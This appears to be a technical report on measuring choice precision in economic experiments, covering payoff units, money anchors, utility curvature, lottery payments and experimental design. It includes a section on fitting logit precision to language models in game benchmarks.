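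Dividing payoffs by their range would have brought back a spurious difference in precision between the games. Payoffs run from 4 to 1,024 points in one of the exponential games and from about 1 to 499 in one of the constant games, so the same λ of 0.015 per point becomes a normalized precision of 15.3 in the exponential game and 7.5 in the constant game. The 1,024-point payoff sets the top of the range even though only 7 percent of pairs reached it when they played turn by turn.

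"Per dollar" can refer to dollars at the stated exchange rate or to expected dollars. At 2 cents a point, estimates of 0.013 to 0.021 per point are 0.65 to 1.05 per dollar. But Hu and colleagues paid each player for only one randomly chosen game out of every six, so a point was worth a third of a cent on average, and the same estimates are 3.9 to 6.3 per expected dollar. Either unit is fine as long as both studies in a comparison use the same one.

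Wright and Leyton-Brown faced this problem on a larger scale when they pooled ten experiments, with 142 games and 13,863 observed choices. A point was worth 1 cent in some experiments and 10 cents in another. In several, each point gave a 1 percent chance of a cash prize. One paid 40 cents a point for only one of its 18 games, so the expected value of a point was about 2.2 cents. They converted every payoff into expected cents before fitting any models.

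If payoffs had not been converted to a common unit of money, a single λ could not have fitted all the experiments, even if all the players had been equally precise. A player whose precision is 0.1 for each cent of payment has a λ of 0.1 per point where a point is worth 1 cent and 1 per point where it is worth 10 cents.

A λ for payoffs in cents becomes 100λ for payoffs in dollars, because a dollar moves the log-odds a hundred times as much as a cent. Wright and Leyton-Brown mistakenly give the converted value as λ/100. The error should not affect their results, since they converted the payoffs and not λ.

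Expected cents are a sensible common unit, but using them assumes that a 1-in-18 chance of 40 cents affects choices as much as 2.2 cents for certain. It also assumes that a cent mattered equally to all the participants, in experiments published between 1994 and 2009. A common unit also doesn't correct for players who care about their opponents' earnings. Their apparent precision changes with the game even though every payoff is in dollars. If two games give different values of λ per dollar, the players may have been noisier in one of them, or money may have been a worse measure of what they wanted in that game.

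### Comparing two groups

Comparing people who face the same options removes the differences between games. Suppose 1,000 students and 1,000 professionals each choose once among the $8, $6 and $3 options.

| | $8 | $6 | $3 | Log-odds, $8 against $6 | Log-odds, $6 against $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 631 | 284 | 85 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Professionals | 491 | 329 | 180 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The professionals' log-odds are half the students'. The professionals may be less careful, valuing a dollar as much as the students do but choosing with a precision of 0.2 per dollar instead of 0.4. Or they may care less about money, so that a dollar is worth half as much to them as to a student, while both groups have a precision of 0.4 per unit of payoff, with the unit defined as the value of a dollar to a student. Both accounts give the professionals log-odds of 0.4 and 0.6, so they fit equally well.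 Doubling the professionals' payments wouldn't separate the two accounts, because under either one the professionals would then choose just as the students do now.

Which group loses more by its mistakes depends on whether the professionals are less careful or care less about money. By not always taking the $8, a student gives up 99 cents on average and a professional $1.56. If the professionals are less careful but value a dollar as much as the students do, they lose more. If they instead value a dollar half as much, losing $1.56 matters to them only as much as losing 78 cents matters to a student, so the students lose more.

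Researchers in marketing and transport have a standard test for such data, which Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere set out in 1993. If two groups have the same payoffs and differ only in precision, one group's log-odds should all be the same multiple of the other's. The analyst fits the groups separately, and then jointly with shared payoffs and one extra parameter, the ratio of the two precisions. With K payoff differences, the separate fits use 2K parameters and the joint fit uses K + 1. To judge how much worse the joint fit is, the analyst compares twice the difference in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

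Here K is 2. The multiple is 0.5 for both pairs of options, so sharing payoffs barely worsens the fit and the test does not reject shared payoffs. Also forcing the ratio to be 1 worsens the fit by about 55.6 on the same measure, against a 5 percent cutoff of 3.84, so the test rejects equal precision. If the professionals' log-odds had been 0.8 and 0.3, the multiple would have been 1 for one pair and 0.25 for the other. No single ratio could fit both pairs, so the analyst would conclude that the groups value the options differently.

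The test can therefore detect groups whose payoffs differ in their proportions, but not groups whose payoffs differ only in overall size, because a difference in size, like a difference in precision, multiplies every log-odds by the same number. The ratio of precisions is identified only if the groups' payoffs match in size as well as in proportion, and the choice data can't show whether the sizes match. Davis, Burton and Kragt, who review these methods, state that the models that estimate differences in error variance apply when the groups have the same underlying preferences.

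The same issue comes up when every person may differ from every other. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig and colleagues (2010) discuss the argument that much of the apparent variety in people's tastes is variety in scale, with all of a person's weights moving up or down together. Those who make this argument infer that some consumers choose more randomly, but the pattern fits equally well if some consumers care less about everything in the survey. The paper's own model allows both scale and tastes to differ, though Davis and colleagues pass on a warning from later work that even this may not separate the two.

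### Fitted precision in language models

Researchers have begun to fit λ to language models too. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had seven models play 1,855 games, including a bluffing game called Strategic Claim. Each player draws a private number from 1 to 6, announces a number that may be higher, and decides which of the opponent's announcements to challenge. Five of the models gave usable estimates of λ.

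| Model | λ | 95% interval | Payoff-normalized λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 0.93–1.31 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73–1.00 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.70–0.86 | 2.63 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.68 | 2.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.47–0.58 | 1.77 |

The last column is λ times the average payoff range in a decision. That range is about 3.4 points for all five models, since they played the same game, so the normalization doesn't change their ranking. It would matter only in a comparison with another game, where using it would mean assuming that noise grows with the range.

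Pechon-Elkins and Chun disclose that they fitted λ with a payoff formula left over from their first version, so λ is not measured in exactly the points of the game. In that formula, a player who holds a 1, claims 6 and escapes a challenge gets 8 points, but in the game the models played, the same claim earns at most 3. The estimates therefore describe how closely the models' choices followed a formula that was in neither the rules nor the prompt. A simpler model, which gives each language model its own fixed rate of bluffing, predicted new choices as well or better. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore treat λ as a summary of fit rather than a measure of rationality.

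Their results for a repeated prisoner's dilemma show how a wrong payoff formula can mislead. In this game, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The language models played very consistently, cooperating in roughly 90 percent of rounds. Yet the estimated λ was 0.00 for all six models with usable data, which is the value for a player who flips a coin. The estimation did not allow λ to be negative, so an estimate of zero means that, by the formula, the actions the models chose were on average worth no more than those they rejected. The formula may have undervalued something that guided the models' choices, such as continued cooperation.

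*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a diagnostic with the same weakness. The diagnostic fixes each game's payoff range at 1, assumes a belief about how likely the other player is to cooperate, divides the log-odds of cooperation by the resulting payoff gap, and restricts the result, λ, to between 0 and 20. The paper reports no values of λ but gives counts from an earlier experiment with GPT-4. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the model cooperated in 0 of 300 runs when the prompt described a business meeting and in 296 of 300 when it described a talk between friends. The diagnostic would give a λ of at least 6.4 for the business meeting and 0 for the friends. GPT-4's behavior was almost perfectly predictable in both cases, so the story more likely changed the model's objective than its precision.

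Bad data can also be mistaken for precise choice. In the first version of their paper, Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated a λ of 1.10 in the prisoner's dilemma for Kimi K2, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They later found that on 78 percent of its moves, the model had used up its limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, and their software had recorded the empty answer as a defection. They withdrew the estimate and several other results.

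Even with good data and the right payoffs, a language model's fitted λ depends on the sampling temperature T, which the experimenter controls. To produce each token, the model gives every candidate a score, and the software picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/T). This is the logit rule with precision 1/T. If a model's scores for its possible answers were 0.53 times their payoffs, the fitted λ would be 0.53 at T = 1 and 1.06 at T = 0.5. Halving the temperature would then bring Claude Haiku almost level with GPT-4o-mini. A model that reasons in writing before it answers will not follow this formula exactly, because the temperature also changes the reasoning.

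Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran all their main games at T = 1 and warn that their estimates mix the models' preferences with the effect of sampling. They tried to measure that effect with Claude Haiku, which bluffed on 55 percent of its low numbers at T = 1 and 57 percent at T = 0.3. If the simple formula held for bluffing as a yes-or-no choice, the second figure should have been about 67 percent. But each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, and an error of that size at T = 1 could put the prediction anywhere from 52 to 80 percent, so ten games at each temperature are too few to show whether the formula holds. Access to the models' token scores would separate the effect of sampling from the model, but it would not separate precision from payoff scale, because the scores contain the product of the two.

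For these reasons, Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the comparison with human values of λ that appeared in their first version. That seems right, because human estimates come from other games with other units, and people have no temperature setting to match.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do compare models with people in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, but they use a different measure. They tested 22 language models on 13 games, also at a temperature of 1. In their version of quantal response, players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A player at level 0 chooses at random, and a player at level k responds to players at lower levels with precision γk. They measure strategic reasoning by the average level, τ. In a game with published human data, 17 of the model setups had a higher τ than human players.

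Changing the payoff unit changes γ but not τ. If every payoff in a game is ten times as large, dividing γ by ten restores all the choice probabilities with τ unchanged. Jia and colleagues interpret γ as the influence of a game's context and complexity, but γ also varies with the scale of the payoffs.

Choice data may also fail to separate τ from γ. Suppose one action is worth 1 point more than the other whatever the opponent does, and a model picks the worse action 18 percent of the time. With τ = 1 and an enormous γ, only level-0 players pick it. They make up 37 percent of the population and choose it half the time, which gives 18 percent. With τ = 2 and γ = 1, there are fewer level-0 players, but the others make mistakes too, and the total is again 18 percent. Jia and colleagues fit both parameters separately for each game, but a symmetric game with two actions supplies only one frequency.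 In such a game, a model with a higher τ may not reason further ahead, because a lower τ with a higher γ could fit its choices just as well.

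## Designing stake changes that measure precision

An experimenter can learn more by changing the payments than from a fixed set of choices, but only with the right kind of change. For example, two people might each choose option 1 over option 2 in 55 percent of cases. One is careless, with a precision (λ) of 0.2 per dollar, and values option 1 at $1 more than option 2. The other is careful, with a precision of 1 per dollar, but values option 1 at only 20 cents more.

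| | Careless person picks option 1 | Careful person picks option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 55% | 55% |
| Every payoff doubled | 60% | 60% |
| $1 added to option 1 | 60% | 77% |

Doubling every payoff moves both men to the same choice probability, 60 percent, so it can't show which of them chooses more precisely. Adding a dollar to the payoff of option 1 can, because the more precise man responds far more strongly to it.

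Write θ for the unknown payoff difference between the options, in dollars. If the experimenter multiplies every payoff by s, the log-odds become λ(sθ) = s(λθ), which is s times a product that the original choices had already revealed. A hundred different values of s would add nothing. If the experimenter instead adds a known sum m to option 1, the log-odds become

λ(θ + m) = λθ + λm.

The log-odds are linear in m. The slope is λ, and the intercept divided by the slope is θ. The added sum is a money anchor.

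Suppose people choose option 1 in 70 percent of cases with no added payment, and in 80 percent when it carries an extra $0.50. The log-odds rise from ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 to ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, so

λ = (1.386 − 0.847)/0.50 = 1.078 per dollar, and θ = 0.847/1.078 = $0.79.

The same line implies that adding 79 cents to option 2 would bring the choices to 50:50. *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2016) proves that this amount reveals the payoff difference even if the researcher doesn't know the shape of the noise, as long as its median is zero.

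Multiplying the payments can also work as an anchor if part of the payoff stays fixed. Suppose option 1 pays $2 more than option 2 but involves a dull task, which the volunteer dislikes by an unknown amount. Doubling the payments adds exactly $2 to option 1's advantage and doesn't change how much she dislikes the task. But if the unknown part is the value she places on her opponent's earnings, and the experimenter doubles those earnings too, the whole payoff difference doubles and the experimenter can again estimate only the product of precision and the payoff difference.

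Economists have used anchors for decades in surveys about things with no market price. Park and Loomis (1992), in *Comparing Models for Contingent Valuation Surveys*, analyzed answers from 490 deer hunters in California. The hunters said whether they would still have made their latest trip if it had cost a certain amount more, an amount that varied at random from hunter to hunter. Cameron had argued in *A new paradigm for valuing non-market goods using referendum data* (1988) that such answers contain more information than ordinary choice data. Using Cameron's method, Park and Loomis estimated that a trip was worth $190 on average and that the scale of the noise was $114, which makes λ about 0.009 per dollar.

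That λ does not measure carelessness, because each hunter answered only once and the noise, with a standard deviation of about $206, includes real differences in how much hunters valued their trips. The hunters also did not have to pay.

### What the anchor assumes

The calculation assumes that λ stays the same when the payment appears, that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last over the range of payments, and that the payment doesn't alter θ. Any of these assumptions can fail. For example, if a canteen offers customers 50 cents to take the soup, they may suspect something is wrong with it. If the offer lowers the soup's value by 20 cents, it improves the option by only 30 cents. The true precision in the example would then be 1.80 per dollar instead of 1.08, and θ would be $0.47 instead of $0.79.

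Even when all the assumptions hold, the anchor measures payoffs in money, not in absolute units of utility. The slope is the product of the precision per unit of utility and the utility of a dollar. Park and Loomis found that an extra dollar of cost lowered the log-odds of a yes by 0.010 for most hunters but by only 0.007 for members of hunting organizations. They concluded that the value of a dollar differed between the groups, but as with the students and professionals earlier, the members could equally have given noisier answers. The anchor can still distinguish someone who cares little about the trip, relative to money, from someone who answers carelessly, which is the more useful distinction for most purposes.

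### When extra money is worth less and less

Many people value the tenth dollar less than the first. A common formula for this is u(x) = x^(1−r), where r = 0 makes utility linear in money and r = 0.5 gives the square root. Multiplying the stakes by s then multiplies every utility difference by s^(1−r) rather than s. If true precision stays constant, an analyst who assumes utility is linear in dollars will estimate that it has changed by a factor of s^(−r).

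With r = 0.5, quadrupling the stakes only doubles the utility differences, so precision per dollar appears to halve even though the person is choosing as carefully as before. An error of about this size is realistic, because Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) estimated r at between 0.42 and 0.44 in three sets of games in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*. At r = 0.43, quadrupling the stakes would make precision per dollar appear to fall by 45 percent.

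Scaling all payments by the same factor cannot distinguish curved utility from growing noise, but the ratios between payoffs within one decision can. Suppose two people each choose repeatedly among $9, $4 and $1. One has linear utility, and her precision falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per dollar when the experimenter quadruples the payments. The other has square-root utility and a constant precision of 0.8 per unit of utility.

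| | Log-odds, $9 against $4 | Log-odds, $4 against $1 | The same log-odds at four times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, precision halves | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 and 1.2 |
| Square-root utility, constant precision | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 and 1.6 |

Quadrupling the stakes doubles both people's log-odds. But at either level of stakes, the ratio of each person's two log-odds is 1.67 for the person with linear utility and 1 for the other. A change in precision can't produce that difference because λ cancels from the ratio.

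Goeree and colleagues built the same idea into a game in which each player has a safe action and a risky one, with payoffs in cents.

| | Left (safe for Column) | Right (risky for Column) |
|---|---|---|
| Up (safe for Row) | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Down (risky for Row) | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

If utility is linear, Column must play Right at least half the time in any logit equilibrium, however noisy the players are. Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Right. Up is worth 320q − 170 more to Row than Down. If q were below one half, this difference would be negative, so Row would play Up less than half the time. Right is worth 170 − 320p more to Column than Left, which is positive when p is below one half. Column would then play Right more than half the time, contradicting the assumption that q is below one half. In the laboratory, Column players chose Right only 35 percent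 of the time. Noise alone can't explain that, but curved utility can, because it makes the risky action less attractive.

When an analyst estimates r and λ together, a change in one can offset a change in the other because r affects the numerical size of utility differences. The gap between 370 and 10 cents is 360 with linear utility but only about 16 with square-root utility, so λ would have to be about 22 times as large to keep choices between those two sums the same. Goeree and colleagues avoid this by rescaling utility so that the worst payoff is 0 and the best is 1. An analyst who compares several levels of stakes has to use the same divisor at every level, because dividing each game's utilities by their own range would cancel the factor s^(1−r) and remove the change in stakes from the model.

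A separate task without an opponent can measure the curvature of utility. Goeree and colleagues had the players of this game also choose ten times between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.70 or $0.10. The chance of the larger amount rose from 10 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Without noise, someone with linear utility switches to the risky lottery at 50 percent, and someone with square-root utility switches at 70 percent.

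The r from such a task may not apply to much larger sums. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) reports that people became sharply more risk averse when real payments were 20, 50 or 90 times as large. The power formula with a single r doesn't allow for this change, so it's safer to measure curvature at the stakes the experiment will use.

### Paying in chances of a prize

An experimenter can also try to remove curvature by paying in lottery tickets. Each point a player earns gives a 1 percent chance of a high prize H instead of a low prize L. A player with k points then has an expected utility of

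u(L) + (k/100)[u(H) − u(L)].

Expected utility is linear in k whatever the shape of u, because only two amounts of money are possible, so twenty points are worth exactly twice as much as ten. This requires players to prefer a higher chance of the better prize and to treat a lottery over tickets as equivalent to the overall chance of winning it implies.

The tickets remove the effect of utility curvature within a game, but not between games with different prizes. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020), in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, raised the stakes by changing the prize. Winners received $22 in one condition and $2.50 in the other, and losers received $2 in both, so the amount at stake was $20 or 50 cents, a ratio of 40. For someone with square-root utility, the ratio is about 20. An analyst who assumed linear utility would find that this person's precision per dollar had halved.

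Keeping the prize fixed and multiplying the points avoids this. Under expected utility, an action that adds 40 percentage points to the chance of winning is worth four times as much as one that adds 10. A money anchor can also be expressed as extra percentage points for choosing one option. However, a chance can't exceed 100 percent, which limits the range of stakes, and players see different numbers at each level. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves showed everyone the same table of points so that larger numbers could not themselves affect behavior.

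People probably do not treat tickets as the theory requires. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, gave 119 people in Heidelberg two standard tasks with tickets for a 5-euro prize. Only 34 percent made the risk-neutral choice in one task and 17 percent in the other. These results were similar to those of earlier studies at the same laboratory in which people chose between sums of money.

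Noisy choosers can easily fail a test of exact risk neutrality. In the task with the 17 percent result, a wrong choice in the fifth row of the menu cost 3.5 tickets, worth 17.5 cents, and that row had a one-in-twenty chance of counting. The mistake therefore cost less than a cent on average, so we should expect many people to make it. But noise ought to produce errors in both directions, and 74 percent of people leaned toward the safe lottery while only 9 percent leaned toward the risky one.

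Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, found a significant shift toward risk neutrality when people were paid in lottery tickets. But one of the three sets of games that Goeree and colleagues analyzed also paid in tickets, and its estimated r of 0.42 was almost the same as the 0.43 and 0.44 for the other two. It therefore seems wise to estimate curvature even in an experiment that pays in tickets. Oechssler and Sofianos also point to the alternative of paying people the average result of many draws from the lottery they choose. In the experiment they cite, most people then behaved as if risk neutral.

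### Opponents who react to the stakes

In a game, changing the stakes can alter the opponent's play and with it the payoff difference the analyst is trying to hold constant. In the two-by-two game used earlier to show equal play at different precisions, with λ = 2 for both players, Up was worth 0.351 more to Row than Down, and Row's log-odds were 0.70. Doubling everyone's payoffs lowered Row's log-odds to 0.48 because Column moved toward Right. An analyst who assumed Column had not reacted would expect Up's advantage to double to 0.702 and would estimate Row's λ at 0.48/0.702 = 0.69, about a third of the true value.

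If Row correctly anticipates Column's play, the analyst can correct the estimate of λ by using Column's observed frequencies. Column played Left 28 percent of the time at the doubled stakes, which makes Up's advantage 0.241 and gives a λ of 2 again.

Experimenters can instead hold the opponent's play fixed. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves did this by choosing whose action would count for whom.

| Player's own prize | Opponent's prize | Source of the opponent's action |
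|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Another player in this group |
| High | High | Another player in this group |
| High | Low | A player in the low–low group |
| Low | High | A player in the high–high group |

Players in the high–low and low–low groups face the same population of opponents, so a difference in their choices comes from their own stakes. Comparing the low–high and low–low groups isolates the effect of the opponent's stakes. The experimenters explained the matching to the players, so the players also knew what their opponent's opponent stood to win. They would not have known this if the experimenters had announced only the opponent's prize.

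A player's beliefs can change with the stakes even when the opponents' actions are held fixed, because a player with more to win may think harder and come to expect something different from the same opponent. The log-odds then change partly because the player's expected payoffs have changed, and the analyst could mistake this for a change in precision. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves therefore also asked players how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was. They randomly chose whether to pay each player for the action or for the stated beliefs, so that players could not use one to insure against the other.

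Aguirregabiria and Xie propose another way to keep the opponent from reacting. Each player privately draws a random bonus for one action, payable whatever the opponent does. Column knows the distribution of Row's bonuses but not which one Row drew, so Column's play can't depend on it. Row's log-odds then lie on the line λ(θ + m) as the bonus m varies, with θ unchanged. Their example of a bonus is extra points toward a student's grade, so payoffs would be measured in grade points instead of dollars.

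Changing only the opponent's payoffs can also test beliefs. In the matching game where Row could win 10, Top's advantage for Row was 10 times the probability of Left, minus 1. Suppose Column plays Left 20, 30 and 50 percent of the time in three versions that differ only in Column's payoffs. Top's advantage is then 1, 2 and 4. If Row's beliefs are correct, Row's log-odds of playing Top rise three times as much between the 20 and 50 percent versions as between the 20 and 30 percent versions. This holds for any λ and payoff scale, because both cancel from the ratio. A different ratio suggests that Row misjudges Column, or that the noise doesn't follow the logit rule.

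The remaining approach is to model the whole equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues computed both players' equilibrium probabilities for each candidate pair of λ and r, then chose the pair that made the observed choices most likely. This requires no special matching and allows for both players' reactions. But the estimate of one player's precision then depends on the model of the other player being right, including the assumption that each correctly anticipates the other's play. If the experimenter can still choose the design, fixing the opponents' play seems preferable.

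### A design checklist

The size of the payments matters as much as the number of choices. The table below uses the earlier example (θ = $0.79, λ = 1.08 per dollar), with an assumed 100 independent choices at each of two payment levels.

| Payments | Share choosing option 1 | Standard error of λ |
|---|---|---|
| None; $0.50 on option 1 | 70% and 80% | 0.66 |
| $1.57 on option 2; none | 30% and 70% | 0.20 |
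| $2.22 on option 2; $0.65 on option 1 | 18% and 82% | 0.13 |

With the 50-cent payment, the 95 percent range for λ runs from −0.2 to 2.4, so we would learn almost nothing about λ. The experiment would need 26 times as many choices to match the precision of the design in the last row. Very large payments also fail. With $5 on option 1, people would choose it 99.8 percent of the time, and in four experiments out of five all 100 choices would be the same, so the log-odds would have no finite estimate.

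- Aim for choice probabilities of about 18 and 82 percent. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, show that these are the best two points for estimating the slope and intercept of a logit line together. They suggest staying between 15 and 85 percent as a general guide.

- If precision is uncertain, start with small payments. The best amounts depend on λ, which is what the experiment is meant to find. In an example from Atkinson and Woods, payments chosen for a slope of 0.5 would require more than 17 times as many observations as the best design if the true slope were 2. Payments chosen for a slope of 2 would require only 2.4 times as many if the true slope were 0.5. A small pilot can supply a first estimate, and the experimenter can adjust the payments as choices come in.

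- Use at least four payment levels. A straight line fits any two points, so a two-level design can't reveal curved utility or a precision that changes with the payment. Spacing the levels evenly wastes observations where nearly everyone chooses alike. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes this point about laboratories that test doses of a chemical, and recommends putting most observations on the two shoulders of the response curve, then checking how well the design would perform under other plausible values. A few choices at levels between and beyond the shoulders would test whether the line is straight.

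- Cross additive changes with multiplicative ones. An anchor at a single scale of payoffs gives one estimate of λ. Repeating it after multiplying all the other payments by ten gives another, and comparing them shows whether precision per dollar has moved with the stakes.

- Randomize the order of the stakes, or give each person only one level. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, estimated an average r of 0.37 for choices at ordinary stakes. At ten times those stakes, r was 0.57 for people who saw only the high stakes and 0.74 for people who had made the low-stakes choices beforehand. Nearly half of the apparent effect of stakes was therefore an effect of order. When people do face several levels, earlier winnings can also change how much they care about later ones. Harrison and colleagues dealt with this by letting people take part in the high-stakes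 task only if they gave up what they had won at low stakes.

- Vary each player's own stakes separately from the opponent's. With two levels for each, this takes four groups. If the budget allows only two, comparing high–low with low–low measures the effect of a player's own stakes, while comparing high–high with low–low mixes it with the opponent's reaction.

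## What players did when the stakes were changed

If a player's precision per dollar (λ) is constant and the opponents' play stays the same, multiplying the stakes by four multiplies the player's log-odds by four. A player who ignores the size of the stakes keeps the same log-odds. In the experiments that allow a comparison, people came much closer to ignoring the size of the stakes than to keeping a constant λ.

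### Quadrupled payoffs at Caltech

The most direct test is in McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000). They ran eight sessions with 12 Caltech students each, who played 50 rounds of each game they faced. The row player chose Up or Down, and the column player chose Left or Right. Row won one prize at Up-Left and another at Down-Right, and Column won in the other two cells. Each unit of payoff was worth 10 cents.

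| Game | Row's two prizes | Column's prize | Nash equilibrium: Up, Left | Logit with λ = 5.38: Up, Left | Actual play: Up, Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 and 1 | 1 | 50%, 10% | 69%, 11% | 64.3%, 24.1% |
| B | 9 and 1 | 4 | 50%, 10% | 55%, 10% | 63.0%, 24.4% |
| C | 36 and 4 | 4 | 50%, 10% | 55%, 10% | 59.4%, 25.7% |
| D | 4 and 1 | 1 | 50%, 20% | 62%, 22% | 55.0%, 32.8% |

Game B multiplies Column's payoffs in game A by four, and game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four. Game D instead changes the relative payoffs by cutting Row's larger prize from 9 to 4. The logit column is an original calculation that applies the λ that best fits game A, 5.38 per unit, to all four games.

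With that λ, Row should play Up 14 percentage points less often in games B and C than in game A. The actual drops were 1 and 5 points. Column should play Left slightly less often at the higher stakes but played it slightly more often. McKelvey and colleagues tested four predictions about payoff magnitude, and none of the effects was significant at the 5 percent level. They also rejected the hypothesis that λ was the same in all the games.

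The students did respond to the payoffs. In game D, where only Row's larger prize was cut, by about half, the share of Up choices fell by 9 points and the share of Left choices rose by 9. This cut changed play more than quadrupling all the payoffs did.

### Comparing λ in games A and C

Separate fits to each game gave a λ of 5.38 per unit in game A (interval 4.73 to 6.25) and 1.97 per unit in game C (interval 1.58 to 2.63). The comparison that follows was calculated for this report and is not from the paper.

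| If students in game C had ... | λ in game C would be |
|---|---|
| kept a constant precision per dollar | 5.38 |
| ignored the scale of the payoffs | 1.35 |
| behaved as McKelvey and colleagues observed | 1.97 (1.58 to 2.63) |

The 1.35 is 5.38 divided by four. If quadrupling the payoffs leaves behavior unchanged, each unit of payoff must have a quarter of its former influence on choice.

The estimate for game C, 1.97, rules out a constant λ by a wide margin. It is also above 1.35, a quarter of game A's estimate of 5.38, but less convincingly, because game A's estimate is uncertain too. A quarter of the upper end of game A's interval is 1.56, just below the lower end of game C's. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply that the product of λ and payoff scale rose by 46 percent (4 × 1.97 / 5.38 = 1.46). It would have risen by 300 percent if λ had stayed constant.

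Even that 46 percent depends on treating all the students as equally precise. McKelvey and colleagues also fitted a model in which λ differs from person to person, and it fit the data significantly better. Its central values of λ were 4.48 in game A and 1.12 in game C, a ratio of almost exactly four to one, so by this estimate the typical student's choices did not respond to the scale of the payoffs.

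That ratio is suggestive but not conclusive. The fitted spread of λ around its central value also differs between the games, so a central value one quarter as large doesn't imply that every player's λ is one quarter as large.

Both models assume equilibrium, and the equilibrium with one common λ fits the games badly. In game A, it predicts a frequency of 11 percent for Left, but the actual frequency was 24 percent. Computing each player's payoff difference from the opponents' actual frequencies, as in the previous section, avoids assuming equilibrium.

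Only Column's payoffs differ between games A and B. Row's play hardly changed, so the new payoffs account for nearly all of the growth in Right's advantage over Left for Column, from 0.29 units to 1.04, or from 2.9 cents to 10.4 cents. Column's log-odds of playing Right were 1.15 in game A and 1.13 in game B. Dividing these log-odds by Right's advantage gives a λ of 4.0 per unit in game A and 1.1 in game B. If Column's λ had stayed at 4.0, Column would have played Right 98 percent of the time in game B instead of 76 percent.

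The diminishing value of money can explain part of this. Column can win only one prize or nothing, so the curvature of utility matters only through the value of that prize. With r = 0.43, which Goeree and colleagues estimated in similar games, 4 units are worth 2.2 times as much as 1 unit. Column's precision per unit of utility then falls by about half between the games instead of by almost three quarters. Eliminating the fall would require an r of 0.94. Students playing for such small amounts would then value a 40-cent prize only 9 percent more than a 10-cent prize, which is hard to believe.

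Row's choices are harder to interpret. In game A, Up was worth 1.41 units more than Down, but Row's log-odds were only 0.59, which gives a λ of 0.42, about a tenth of Column's in the same game. If r is 0.43, the 9-unit prize is worth only 3.5 times the 1-unit prize, Up's advantage nearly disappears, and Row's λ rises to 7. We can learn little about Row's precision from an estimate that changes this much with a plausible change in utility, and fitting a single λ to both players hides how sensitive Row's estimate is.

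Friedman (2019) offers a different explanation for weak effects of payoff magnitude. In this model, players choose the best action given their beliefs about the opponent, but those beliefs are noisy. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the best action for any belief, so it doesn't change the distribution of choices. Row still plays Up more often when Row's prize for Up rises relative to the others. The model therefore predicts that players respond to relative payoffs but not to their scale, which is roughly how the Caltech students behaved.

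### A forty-fold change in stakes

A fourfold change may be too small for people to notice when the sums are a few cents. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves varied the stakes by a factor of forty. Players earned chances of a prize, with either $20.00 or 50 cents at stake. Their 1,714 participants each made one paid decision. They recruited 834 on Amazon Mechanical Turk in January 2020 and 880 on Prolific in January 2026, and the two groups' results were very similar.

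Each participant played one of two games with four actions. The table shows the easier game, with each payoff given as the percentage chance of winning the prize.

| Own action | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 | Opponent plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Action 4 pays less than action 3, and action 3 pays less than action 2, whatever the opponent does. A player who expects the opponent to notice this should choose action 1, which pays more than action 2 if the opponent avoids actions 3 and 4. The harder game requires one more step of this reasoning, and in that game only action 4 is a mistake against every opponent.

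Raising a player's own stakes improved their decisions. The share of players who chose the best action given their stated beliefs rose from about 40 to 50 percent to between 60 and 70 percent, with gains of 20.8 percentage points in the easier game and 15.8 points in the harder one. Players also took over 40 percent longer to decide. Raising the opponent's stakes had much weaker effects.

These results contradict any theory in which the scale of payoffs has no effect. Nash equilibrium is one such theory, and so is Friedman's model of noisy beliefs, at least when the noise doesn't depend on the stakes.

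Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves fitted logit models and found greater sensitivity to payoffs at high stakes, but they do not print the fitted values that would show the size of the increase. The figures below come from a new logit fit to their choice frequencies. In each comparison, both groups faced opponents with low stakes, so the opponents' play was the same.

| Game | Own stakes | Chose the best reply | Chose an action that is always worse | Sensitivity per percentage point | λ per dollar |
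|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | $0.50 | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.032 | 6.4 |
| Easier | $20.00 | 49.8% | 15.2% | 0.066 | 0.33 |
| Harder | $0.50 | 32.4% | 10.8% | 0.042 | 8.4 |
| Harder | $20.00 | 42.9% | 5.9% | 0.069 | 0.34 |

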